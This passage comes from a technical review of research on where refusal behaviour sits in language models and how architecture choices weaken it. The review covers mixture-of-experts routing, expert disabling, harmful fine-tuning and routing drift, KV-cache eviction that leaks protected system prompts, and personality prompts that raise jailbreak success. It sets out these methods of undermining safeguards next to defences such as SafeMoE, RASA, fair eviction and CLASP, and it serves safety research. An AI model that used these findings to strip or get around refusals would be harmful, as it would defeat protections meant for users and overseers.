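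In Llama, the most influential component was an attention head after ordinary supervised training, but a feed-forward layer when the supervised examples included reasoning. The architecture and pretraining were identical, so post-training must have caused the change. That attention head reduced refusal, as did the heads behind the refusal cliff.

In Qwen, feed-forward layers dominated whichever post-training method the researchers used. The strongest head after preference training had an effect of only +0.19. The post-training method can't explain this difference from Llama. The cause could be pretraining rather than architecture, since the two models have broadly similar designs but very different pretraining data. Zhou and colleagues' finding that models with the same base share important heads also fits an effect of pretraining. Gemma's developers trained it by distillation from a larger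 model, which is another possible cause of differences between models.

The method may understate the role of attention because the researchers looked for important components only in the five layers where exchanging the whole residual stream had the largest effect. These were mostly late layers, which already contain what earlier heads have gathered, so the search could miss an essential head that detects harm early on. The rankings also varied when the researchers resampled the requests, especially in Gemma, where many components had similar effects. Preference training used a different set of prompts because it needs pairs of replies.

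The same experiment suggests that spreading refusal over more components may not be enough to make it robust. What the model learned to refuse evidently mattered more than which components carried the refusal. Gemma's refusals were about equally spread after supervised and preference training, but it gave harmful answers to 44.2% of disguised requests in one case and 3.4% in the other. In Qwen, refusal stayed in the feed-forward layers throughout, while its rate of harmful answers ranged from 18.8% to 36.6%.

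The evidence for an effect of training is therefore much stronger than for an effect of architecture. Yin and colleagues' repair supports this conclusion, since it restored most refusals with 700 examples and without changing the attention design. None of these experiments varied the number of heads or the attention window while holding pretraining fixed, and none showed how much refusal depends on attention in mixture-of-experts models.

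## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

Most of the evidence on attention heads comes from dense models, but many newer open models have mixture-of-experts layers. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) lists recent versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Kimi and Gemma among them. In these layers, a router chooses a few experts to process each token. If refusal depends on particular experts, routing tokens to different ones could weaken it.

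### How a router chooses experts

In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router multiplies a token's residual-stream vector $x$ by a weight matrix $\Psi$, which gives one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$r = \Psi x, \qquad p_e = \frac{\exp(r_e)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j)}$$

The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

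$$y = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_e\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two per token, and the token "kill" in the Python question gets the scores 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The layer outputs $0.4\,\mathrm{FFN}_1(x) + 0.3\,\mathrm{FFN}_2(x)$, and experts 3 and 4 do no work. (Some models rescale the selected weights so that they add up to 1.)

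Suppose further training raises expert 3's score to 1.39, the same as expert 1's. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.08, and expert 3 replaces expert 2. Expert 2's probability fell by only 0.05, but its weight in the output dropped from 0.3 to zero. Dense layers have no such jumps, which is one reason to suspect that mixture-of-experts models lose learned behaviour more easily.

Real models have many more experts, in very different arrangements:

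| Model | Layers with experts | Experts per layer | Experts run per token | Weights used per token | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 12.9 billion | 46.7 billion |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2.8 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 3.3 billion | 30.5 billion |

### Disabling a few experts

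Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEx*, looked for experts that refusal depends on. They counted how often four chat models used each expert for plain harmful requests, disguised versions of the same requests, and harmless requests. These counts vary with the sample, so the researchers drew several samples and kept only the experts that ranked among the most used in all of them.

Some experts were active for both plain and disguised harmful requests, and the researchers took these to detect harmful content. Linear probes on their outputs separated harmful from harmless requests better than probes on randomly chosen experts nearby. Other experts were active only for the plain requests, which the models mostly refuse. The researchers took these to control refusal, and tested this by making them unavailable to the router:

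| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The 22% drop that Lai and colleagues report for Qwen3 is in percentage points, and amounts to 23.5% of the original refusal rate. That is a large effect for 12 of 6,144 experts, or 0.2%. However, Lai and colleagues chose these 12 from among the most frequently used experts. Each token in Qwen3 passes through $8 \times 48 = 384$ experts, so if a token always used all 12, they would make up 3% of the experts it passes through. The model also kept about three quarters of its refusals, so most of them did not depend on these 12 experts alone.

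The method of selecting experts made a big difference. Without repeated sampling, disabling 15 experts lowered Qwen3's refusal rate by only 7 points. The researchers did not report how disabling randomly chosen experts affected refusal, or test whether the altered models still worked normally. *RASET* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) repeated the intervention on five models and found that accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by 24.5 points on average. Some of the lost refusals may therefore reflect general damage to the models.

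### What one expert's output contains

Marbut and colleagues studied the refusal direction instead of disabling experts. Arditi and colleagues had computed this direction from the whole residual stream, which combines the outputs of attention, the experts and all earlier layers. Marbut and colleagues computed a separate direction from each expert's output, then compared the effect of subtracting one expert's direction with that of subtracting the whole layer's. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE, each with no system prompt, with a short instruction to refuse, and with a longer safety prompt.

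The models answered 66% to 94% of harmful requests after the whole layer's direction was subtracted. Subtracting a single expert's direction recovered 78% of this effect on average when the expert could come from any layer. The average was only 54% when the direction had to come from the layer and token position where the whole-layer direction worked best, so the most effective expert is often in a different layer.

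These percentages divide one attack success rate by another, without subtracting the requests that the models answered without any intervention. Mixtral with no system prompt answered 46% of harmful requests before the intervention and about 45% after the researchers subtracted one expert's direction at the whole layer's location. This counts as 49% recovery, although the intervention had no measurable effect. Subtracting the rates without intervention in all nine combinations of model and system prompt lowers the two averages to about 73% and 45%. Results also varied widely between models. At the whole layer's location, one expert accounted for nearly all of the effect in OLMoE and none in Mixtral.

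Safety-related system prompts made the experts' directions less useful. At the whole layer's location, interventions on experts recovered 76% of the effect without a system prompt and 46% with one, before correction for the normal rates. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts hold refusal behaviour learned in training, while attention brings in refusal based on the system prompt's instructions. They did not measure attention's contribution separately, so this is a hypothesis.

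A useful direction in an expert's output also doesn't show that the model needs that expert. Getting outputs from every expert required overriding the router, so some directions come from experts that would normally have processed few of the tokens.

### Routing follows topic more than refusal

If a model refused by sending harmful requests to special refusal experts, its routing should change when it switches from refusing to complying. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant reply, and comparing the eight most used experts in each layer. They also took harmless coding and translation requests and added text that induces a refusal.

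| What the researchers compared | Experts in common, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Refusal and compliance, same harmful request (Qwen3) | 7.18 |
| Refusals of two different harmful requests (Qwen3) | 6.71 |
| Coding request, with and without induced refusal | 7.04 |
| Translation request, with and without induced refusal | 7.68 |
| Coding and translation requests, both with induced refusal | 2.93 |

Changing the topic from coding to translation replaced most of the busiest experts, while inducing a refusal replaced about one in eight or fewer. In gpt-oss, refusal and compliance shared an average of 7.92 of the eight busiest experts.

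The last test paired harmful requests with harmless ones on a similar topic. The routing divergence within these pairs was 0.10, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for randomly paired requests. But the published list contains only seven pairs, and some differ in more than intent, such as one that contrasts turning a city into ruins with building a beautiful city. The test shows that routing depends more on topic than on harmful intent, but it doesn't rule out an effect of intent.

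Topic-driven routing is compatible with Lai and colleagues' results. An overlap of 7.18 experts out of 8 leaves a difference of 0.82 per layer, or about 39 across Qwen3's 48 layers, which is more than three times the number of experts that Lai and colleagues disabled. A small change in each layer's routing could therefore still matter. Another possibility is that the same experts process a request whether the model refuses or complies, and the decision depends on what they compute.

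### Experts that are used and experts that matter

A router can select an expert often even if that expert doesn't have much influence on refusal. Marbut and colleagues counted how much more often the router ranked each expert first for harmful requests than for harmless ones. This difference hardly predicted how well the expert's direction worked, with correlations between −0.35 and 0.32. Experts with large differences provided clearly better directions than other experts only in gpt-oss-20b.

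Counting only the top-ranked expert may partly explain why safety behavior appears concentrated in a few experts. In gpt-oss, the router gives the top expert only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, and all four contribute to the output. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, the concentration largely disappeared.

Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, compared two rankings of the experts in five models, one by how often each expert was used and one by a gradient that measures how strongly the model's predictions of the prompt text depend on the router weights for that expert. They computed both rankings from 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, then disabled small groups of top-ranked experts while the models answered 100 other harmful requests.

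Experts chosen by gradient had a larger effect on refusal than the same number chosen by frequency in 24 of 25 comparisons. This was also true in 24 of 25 comparisons when the two groups handled similar shares of the routing for harmful prompts. When the groups also had the same number of experts in every layer, the experts chosen by gradient had the larger effect in 23 comparisons and tied in two. The 25 comparisons cover five group sizes in each of five models, and the larger groups contain the smaller ones, so the comparisons are not independent.

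Disabling experts chosen by gradient reduced refusals in all five models. Out of 100 requests, OLMoE's refusals fell from 34 to 9, DeepSeekMoE's from 82 to 59, and Qwen3's from 94 to 74, while Mixtral refused 9 fewer requests and Qwen1.5-MoE 12 fewer. Disabling experts chosen by frequency made OLMoE refuse more often. Hand labelling found no incoherent replies, so the altered models were still answering the requests. The gradient is based on predicting the prompt rather than refusing it, and it is unclear why it identifies experts that matter for refusal.

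Siddiky and colleagues' results for Qwen3 conflict with those of Lai and colleagues, who lowered refusal by 22 points by disabling 12 experts. In Siddiky and colleagues' tests, disabling ten experts chosen by gradient removed only one of Qwen3's 94 refusals, and disabling ten chosen by frequency removed four. Removing twenty refusals required disabling 57 experts. The two groups chose experts differently, which probably explains part of the conflict. Lai and colleagues compared plain with disguised harmful requests and recorded routing while the model wrote its reply, whereas Siddiky and colleagues compared harmful with harmless prompts and recorded routing only on the prompt. The test requests also differed.

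Zhang and colleagues found that frequency identified influential experts better than a gradient did, but they altered the experts' weights instead of disabling them, and their gradient measured refusal directly.

Most of these findings are consistent with refusal being spread unevenly over many experts. Disabling a few influential experts would then remove some refusals but not all. A single expert's output could contain a strong refusal signal without being the only source of it, and routing could still mostly follow topic. The results do not support the stronger claim that harmful requests go to a separate set of refusal experts. As with attention heads, how concentrated refusal appears to be depends heavily on how researchers choose the components and how many they disable.

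### Routing drift after fine-tuning

Further training changes the router's choices even if nobody disables an expert. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, define routing drift for a harmful request $x$ as the divergence between the router's probabilities before and after fine-tuning:

$$d(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x; w_{\text{original}}) \,\|\, p(x; w_{\text{fine-tuned}})\big)$$

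Here $p$ is the list of probabilities over the experts in a layer, and $w$ stands for the model's weights. In the four-expert example, the drift is $0.8\ln 1.2 + 0.2\ln 0.6 \approx 0.044$. Even this small drift corresponds to a change in one of the two experts the layer runs.

Fine-tuning OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 5,500 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, steadily shifted their routing at the last token of harmful requests and led them to give more harmful answers. Both effects were much larger when the models were trained on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. In OLMoE, routing shifted most in the later layers.

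Drift and harmful answers were strongly correlated during training. This is weak evidence that drift caused the harmful answers, because almost any measure of change grows as fine-tuning continues. Fine-tuning also weakens refusal in dense models, which have no router. A better test is to prevent the drift and see whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Keeping the original routing

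Kim and colleagues' method, SafeMoE, adds a penalty for drift to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(\ell)}_\tau(x; w_{\text{original}}) \,\|\, p^{(\ell)}_\tau(x; w)\big)$$

The average runs over a set of harmful requests $x$ and all layers $\ell$. The temperature $\tau$ divides the router's scores before the softmax. With $\tau = 0.5$, the probabilities in the example change from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, so the penalty depends more on the top-ranked experts.

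The method needs only 100 harmful requests and no example refusals. It stores the original model's routing for those requests in advance and normally applies the penalty once per pass through the training data. The table shows the share of harmful requests that models answered unsafely. For the first three rows, models were trained on a useful task mixed with 500 harmful examples. For the rest, they were trained on 500 harmful examples alone.

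| Model and training | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| OLMoE, database queries | 0% | 64% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, database queries | 0% | 72% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |

Scores on the useful tasks stayed within about one point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. Training OLMoE took 17 seconds (2.1%) longer. Mixing safe examples into the training data added about the same amount of training time, but left the rate for OLMoE on summaries at 46%. The best of the other defences Kim and colleagues tried reduced it to 13%.

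These results show that the penalty preserves refusal, but not that it works through routing alone. The router computes its scores from the residual stream, and the penalty can change any weight that fine-tuning can change. Keeping the scores stable therefore also tends to keep the model's internal representation of harmful requests close to the original. Cao and colleagues found that this representation shifts at the end of the chat template when dense models lose refusal. Researchers could isolate the router's role by restoring the original routing in a fine-tuned model without changing its weights.

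Keeping the routing unchanged does not guarantee refusal if the experts have changed. Zhang and colleagues found that deliberately altering the experts could still undermine refusal in models trained with SafeMoE.

### A shortcut in safety training

Routing can also make safety training look more effective than it is. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang et al., 2026) calls this problem an alignment shortcut. Suppose a disguised harmful request normally reaches experts that help with it. Safety training can teach those experts to refuse, or it can teach the router to send the request to experts that already refuse. Both reduce the training loss, but rerouting leaves the unsafe experts unchanged, so a request with a new disguise may still reach them.

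The researchers tested for this shortcut by restoring routing. They trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse harmful requests in three kinds of disguise. They then forced the trained model to use the original model's routing while it read each prompt. The table gives the share of harmless replies:

| Disguise | Original model | After safety training | After safety training, with original routing |
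|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 47% | 99% | 61% |
| Nested story | 10% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasive wording | 24% | 100% | 55% |

Much of the improvement depended on the new routing. With the original routing restored, the model still kept about a quarter to a half of its gains, so the training had also changed what some experts do. Liang and colleagues report a similar loss after restoring the routing in Mixtral. General damage from combining old routing with new weights is unlikely to explain the loss, since incoherent replies would normally count as harmless. However, the experts had been trained together with the new routing, so refusal may depend on that combination even if the router did not learn to avoid unsafe experts. The trained model used the experts associated with successful disguises 15% to 18% less often, as expected if the router had learned the shortcut.

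The safety training in this comparison was unusually damaging. OLMoE models whose weights were all trained this way refused between 72% and 100% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, and one solved about 1% of school mathematics problems. No one has yet tested whether ordinary safety training, which mixes refusals with many helpful answers, produces the same shortcut.

### Repairing the experts before the router

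Liang and colleagues' repair, RASA, trains the experts and the router in turn, so that rerouting cannot take the place of changing the experts. It starts from pairs of requests with the same harmful intent: a plain version that the model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. Each expert $e$ gets the score

$$\Delta_e = P(e \text{ active} \mid \text{disguised}) - P(e \text{ active} \mid \text{plain})$$

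The method selects the 10% to 15% of experts in each layer with the highest scores. Liang and colleagues call these experts safety-critical, a term that other researchers use for almost the opposite kind of expert. The experts Liang and colleagues select are active when the model fails to refuse, whereas Lai and colleagues' control experts are active when it refuses.

With the router frozen, the selected experts learn to produce a refusal $y$ to each disguised request $x$:

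$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expert}} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The experts are then frozen, and the router learns to treat disguised requests like plain ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p^{(\ell)}_{\text{plain}} \,\|\, \bar p^{(\ell)}_{\text{disguised}}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\bar p^{(\ell)}$ the average routing probabilities in layer $\ell$. The whole cycle runs three times.

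Before training, OLMoE gave harmless replies to 10% to 47% of disguised requests and Qwen3 to 4% to 9%. After training on all three disguises, the rates rose to 98% to 100% for OLMoE and 100% for Qwen3. In versions of OLMoE trained on one disguise each, restoring the original routing lowered the rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave rates 4 to 5 points lower.

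The repair seems to come from the experts that the method selected. Restoring only those experts to their original weights reduced the share of harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts reduced it to 92%. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%.

Teaching randomly selected experts to refuse also stopped the disguise used in training. Many different experts can evidently learn to refuse, so success with the carefully chosen ones doesn't mean that refusal was originally located there. Choosing experts carefully does keep the model more useful, because the models trained with random experts refused harmless questions more often, by 22 to 72 percentage points.

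Between 86% and 96% of the selected experts were in the first four of OLMoE's 16 layers. The experts that Siddiky and colleagues chose using gradients were, on average, about two thirds of the way through their models, and Kim and colleagues found the most routing drift in OLMoE's later layers. These results are compatible because the first measures where disguises change routing, the second where predictions are sensitive to routing, and the third where fine-tuning alters it.

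RASA made both models refuse more harmless questions. The refusal rate on these questions rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3. General test scores mostly stayed the same or improved slightly. Finding the experts took about 20 minutes for OLMoE and 90 minutes for Qwen3 on one high-end graphics processor, and each round of training then took 4 and 9 minutes, respectively, on four processors. The developer also needs a varied supply of disguised requests that work on the model. When Qwen3 was trained only on requests with altered characters, it gave harmless replies to 50% of nested stories and 18% of persuasive requests.

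Conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns remain difficult to defend against. With a version of RASA adapted to these conversations, the model gave harmless replies to only 45% to 55% of requests from an attacker that adjusted to its answers.

Liang and colleagues also tested SafeMoE against the three disguises, and it helped little. OLMoE's rates of harmless replies rose from 47%, 10% and 24% to 53%, 18% and 30%. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results, because SafeMoE preserves a model's existing refusals during further training and isn't designed to repair weaknesses the original model already had.

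### Experts that always run

Some models avoid part of the dependence on routing by design. They add shared experts $g_s$, which process every token, to the experts that the router selects:

$$y = \sum_s g_s(x) + \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_e\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

Developers introduced shared experts to hold knowledge that many tokens need, so that routed experts don't each have to learn it. Meng and colleagues examined four models with shared experts and found that these experts also contain neurons important for safety. These neurons were 63% as dense in shared experts as in routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, and 86% to 89% as dense in the other three models.

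The SEAL defence uses DPO to train small added sets of weights in the shared experts only, amounting to 0.06% to 0.25% of the model. Across several kinds of attack, it reduced success rates by up to 60%, while average scores on five general tests fell by at most 1.4%. Combining SEAL with a defence that protects the router lowered the attack success rate to 4.8%, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defence alone.

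Meng and colleagues argue that safety behaviour in a shared expert remains active whatever the router does. The router cannot skip a shared expert, but the model can still lose refusal in other ways. The routed experts add their outputs to the same sum and could outweigh the shared expert's output, and fine-tuning can change the shared expert's weights.

### Comparing dense and mixture-of-experts models

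Lai and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable than dense ones. When they disguised harmful requests, the refusal rate of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B fell by 48.4 points, from 93.6% to 45.2%. The refusal rate of the dense Qwen3-32B fell by 27.8 points, from 92.6% to 64.8%.

The two models have similar total sizes and started with similar refusal rates, but the dense model uses about ten times as many weights for each token and may simply be better at recognising a disguised request. The researchers compared finished models and did not control how the developers had trained them. Their comparison for the older Qwen1.5 family is even less balanced, because the mixture-of-experts model has 14.3 billion weights and the dense model has 32 billion.

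Other evidence that seems to show a weakness specific to mixture-of-experts models also lacks a comparison with dense models. Kim and colleagues found that several defences designed for dense models worked poorly on mixture-of-experts models, but they didn't run the same tests on dense ones. Dense models can be fragile too, as Yu and colleagues showed by removing neurons and Qi and colleagues showed through harmful fine-tuning.

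Routing gives refusal an additional way to fail, but it is unproven that mixture-of-experts models are more fragile overall because of their architecture. A fair test would compare a dense and a mixture-of-experts model with the same pretraining data, safety training and evaluations. The models could match in total weights or in weights used per token, but not both, so doing each comparison in turn would be more informative. Researchers would also need several pretraining runs of each design to rule out chance differences. No study found so far makes such a comparison.

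## Caches, recurrent memory, early exits and diffusion decoding

Besides using expert routing, models can save memory or time by discarding stored context, compressing it into a fixed-size memory, skipping layers or generating many tokens at once. Any of these can remove an instruction or the computation that normally leads to a refusal. Operators can make some of these changes after the developer has tested the model.

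### The key-value cache

For each new token, a transformer's attention heads need the keys and values of all earlier positions. Software stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Llama 3.1 8B stores 1,024 key numbers and 1,024 value numbers per token in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 131 kilobytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens.

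Many systems therefore evict part of the cache. If $I$ is the set of positions they keep, a head's output becomes

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \in I} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \in I} a_{ij} = 1$$

The remaining tokens share the attention that the evicted ones would have received. Later tokens may still carry some information from an evicted instruction, but the model can no longer attend to the instruction itself.

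Eviction policies differ in which tokens they keep. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, and SnapKV keeps those that the last few tokens of the prompt attend to most. None of these policies takes into account whether a token belongs to a safety rule.

### Instructions that disappear first

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five eviction policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They wrote system prompts that combined an ordinary instruction about how to answer with an instruction not to reveal the prompt. They compressed only the system prompt, then either gave the model a normal task or asked it to repeat its instructions.

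When the protective instruction came first, the models mostly kept following the ordinary instruction even at high compression, but they soon began to reveal its text. They leaked most at intermediate compression, because when very few cache entries remained, the models had lost much of the text they could have revealed along with the protective instruction. An operator who tests only light and extreme compression could therefore miss the worst leakage.

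Much of the problem came from uneven eviction. Suppose the protective instruction has 60 tokens, the ordinary one after it has 180, and the cache holds 120. StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 116, so the protective instruction loses 56 of its 60 tokens. When the researchers reversed the order, the ordinary instruction deteriorated much faster.

Their remedy, fair eviction, keeps the same share of each instruction:

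$$\frac{b_X}{n_X} = \frac{b_Y}{n_Y}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in an instruction and $b$ the number kept. In the example, the protective instruction keeps 30 tokens and the ordinary one 90. The original policy still chooses which tokens to keep within each instruction.

Chen and colleagues scored fair eviction by averaging the gain in instruction-following and the reduction in leakage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. When 40% to 70% of the cache was evicted, StreamingLLM improved by 0.22 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen. SnapKV improved by about 0.05 on both, while H2O's gain on Llama was only 0.006, well within the variation between compression levels. Evicting equal shares is not sufficient, because the policy may still drop the wrong words. K-Norm, which selects tokens by the size of their key vectors, already evicted fairly evenly and still leaked a lot. Keeping a hand-picked phrase from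 the protective instruction in the cache also helped, and for H2O on Qwen it helped much more than fair eviction (0.11 compared with 0.02).

Fair eviction requires software that can identify where each instruction starts and ends. That is feasible for a fixed system prompt but harder for a growing conversation, which the researchers did not test. They also measured obedience to a written rule rather than refusal of harmful requests, which is partly stored in the weights, where eviction can't remove it.

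### Refusals that keywords miss

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, tested how a smaller cache affects refusal. They gave 200 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B, each after a safety prompt and 2,048 tokens of harmless filler. The model responded to each request once with the full cache and once with about 30% of it, made up of the first four tokens and the end of the prompt.

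They scored the same replies with a list of refusal phrases and with HarmBench's classifier, a language model trained to recognise harmful help. The table shows the share of replies that each method counted as refusals in the main test and in variations on it.

| Test | Phrases, full cache | Phrases, 30% | Classifier, full cache | Classifier, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, main test | 98.0% | 80.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
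| Without a safety prompt | 99.0% | 79.0% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| With SnapKV | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| With official HarmBench requests | 91.0% | 86.5% | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 96.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.0% | 39.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In the main test, the model appears to refuse far less often when replies are scored with the phrase list, but not when they are scored with the classifier. A human annotator read 56 replies on which the two disagreed and sided with the classifier on 53. Most were soft refusals, which withhold help without a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions stayed at 50%, so the model had not generally broken down.

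Losing the safety prompt can't be the main cause, since refusal phrases became just as rare without one. Text length mattered more. The rate of these phrases did not change without filler and fell by only 3 points with 512 tokens of filler. Keeping the first 64 tokens instead of the first four raised the rate from 80.5% to 87.5%.

The test was also fairly unlikely to disrupt refusals, because the software evicted entries only after the model had read the whole prompt. The end of the prompt, which contained the harmful request and the template tokens after it, stayed in the cache. Leong and colleagues found that much of the information behind a refusal is at those template tokens. With the official HarmBench requests, the classifier still recorded 4.5 points fewer refusals, so compression can cause a real loss. The Llama result is harder to interpret because the classifier checks for harmful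 help and would also pass a garbled reply, and the annotator's 56 replies are too few to cover the more than 100 disagreements on Llama.

*AnchorKV* (2026) describes how an attention-based policy can evict the words that reveal a harmful request when a long disguise around the request attracts too much of the attention. Its remedy adds a penalty, based on a precomputed reference for harm, to the score that decides which tokens stay. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that storing the whole cache at lower numerical precision can also cause sudden losses of refusal, at levels of precision that differ between models. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal these losses.

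### Ordinary system prompts

An instruction unrelated to safety may still affect refusal. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses "operational state" for the condition that earlier context puts a model in. The paper distinguishes this from decoding settings, such as temperature, and runtime settings, such as numerical precision. The main experiments changed only the system prompt, and an additional one varied the temperature. None tested cache compression.

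The researchers prepared disguised harmful requests against seven chat models without a system prompt, then reused them after prompts that gave the model one of five personalities. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the attack success rate. Some increases would occur by chance with five personalities to choose from, but the largest were far too big to be explained that way. Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 2% to 58% with a conscientious personality. Other rates fell, including Llama 3.1 8B's, which dropped from 54% to 2% under a different attack. No personality was safer across all models and attacks. The models refused every request when it was not disguised.

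To summarise how much a model's rate varies, Park and colleagues propose

$$\mathrm{SSI} = 1 - 2\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the attack success rate across states. Llama-2-7B's rates under the first attack were 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%. Their standard deviation is 0.20, so the score is 0.60, where 1 would mean no variation. A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. Vicuna-7B scored 0.98 because the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time in every state.

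In Llama-2-13B, the average internal state just before the reply, measured along a direction that separated successful from failed attacks, correlated closely with the attack success rate, though across only six conditions. Still, if a personality prompt can shift refusal this much, evicting half of that prompt from the cache might also shift it, so a test of compression should use the operator's actual system prompt.

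### Memory that later text can overwrite

Some models replace attention, in all or most layers, with a recurrent memory of fixed size. State-space models such as Mamba are the best-known kind. For each token $x_t$, a layer updates its state $h_t$ and computes an output $y_t$:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t$$

The first term keeps part of the old state and the second adds the new token. $A$ and $D$ are fixed after training, while the layer computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the step size $\Delta_t$ from the current input. The state takes up as much memory after ten tokens as after a million, so the layer has to discard most details of a long text.

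The step size lets the text influence how quickly the layer forgets. For a single number in the state with $A = -1$, a step size of 0.1 preserves $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of the old value at each token, so about 14% is left after twenty tokens. One token with a step size of 5 leaves $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. A transformer with a full cache can still attend to the original instruction at this point, but a recurrent layer has no other copy of it.

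*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) addresses attacks on the memory of recurrent models. In their earlier experiments, short passages made Mamba's state shrink so quickly that the model permanently lost information from earlier in the text. Hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with attention, were also affected. Jamba failed to retrieve information, and the passages made prompt injections more effective. The experiments didn't measure refusal, but a system prompt at the start of the text is stored in the same state, so it might be lost too.

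CLASP is a separate detector that scans documents before the main model reads them. It runs each document through a Mamba model and records the outputs of its layers, which spike at passages that damage the model's memory. A classifier then uses these outputs to label each token. The researchers trained the classifier on three versions of 2,483 résumés: the originals, copies with harmful passages, and copies with harmless passages of similar form in the same places. The harmless passages keep the classifier from learning only to detect inserted text.

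CLASP achieved an F1 score of 95.9% on tokens and 99.3% on whole documents when the test passages had also appeared in training. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the detector flags. When training excluded all passages similar in structure to the test passages, the document score averaged 91.6%. In the worst of these tests, it was 82.2%, and CLASP missed about one in six harmful documents.

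CLASP processes about 1,000 tokens per second and works with any main model. But Le Mercier and colleagues used only résumés and 15 harmful passages, and did not test the detector against attackers who know about it. Its false alarms often involved semicolons and the word "I", so they recommend that a person review flagged résumés. CLASP can't restore lost instructions. An operator could try repeating the safety rules after each untrusted document, but the researchers did not test this.

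Apart from this weakness, recurrent models seem to represent refusal much as transformers do. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a probe for harmful requests on a transformer, then used a rotation to map the probe's direction into the recurrent model Falcon-Mamba. A rotation can't stretch or reshape the space, so it has little freedom to create a false match. The transferred probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. On a difficult category left out of training, it reached an AUC of 0.75, close to the 0.78 of Falcon-Mamba's own probe. Removing the transferred refusal direction weakened refusal far more than removing a random direction.

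They also found that the direction controls refusal only if researchers compute it from a layer's new output, before the model adds that output to the residual stream. This finding might help explain why an earlier ablation made the recurrent model RWKV produce nonsense. The finding is harder to reconcile with the results of Arditi and colleagues, who controlled refusal with directions computed from the residual stream.

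### Stopping early or skipping layers

Models can also save time by using fewer layers. With an early exit, the model predicts the next token from an intermediate layer. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 to two Llama models with 32 layers. Each exit has a small trained module $g_k$ that converts the residual stream $H_k$ after layer $k$ into a form that the model's usual output layer can read:

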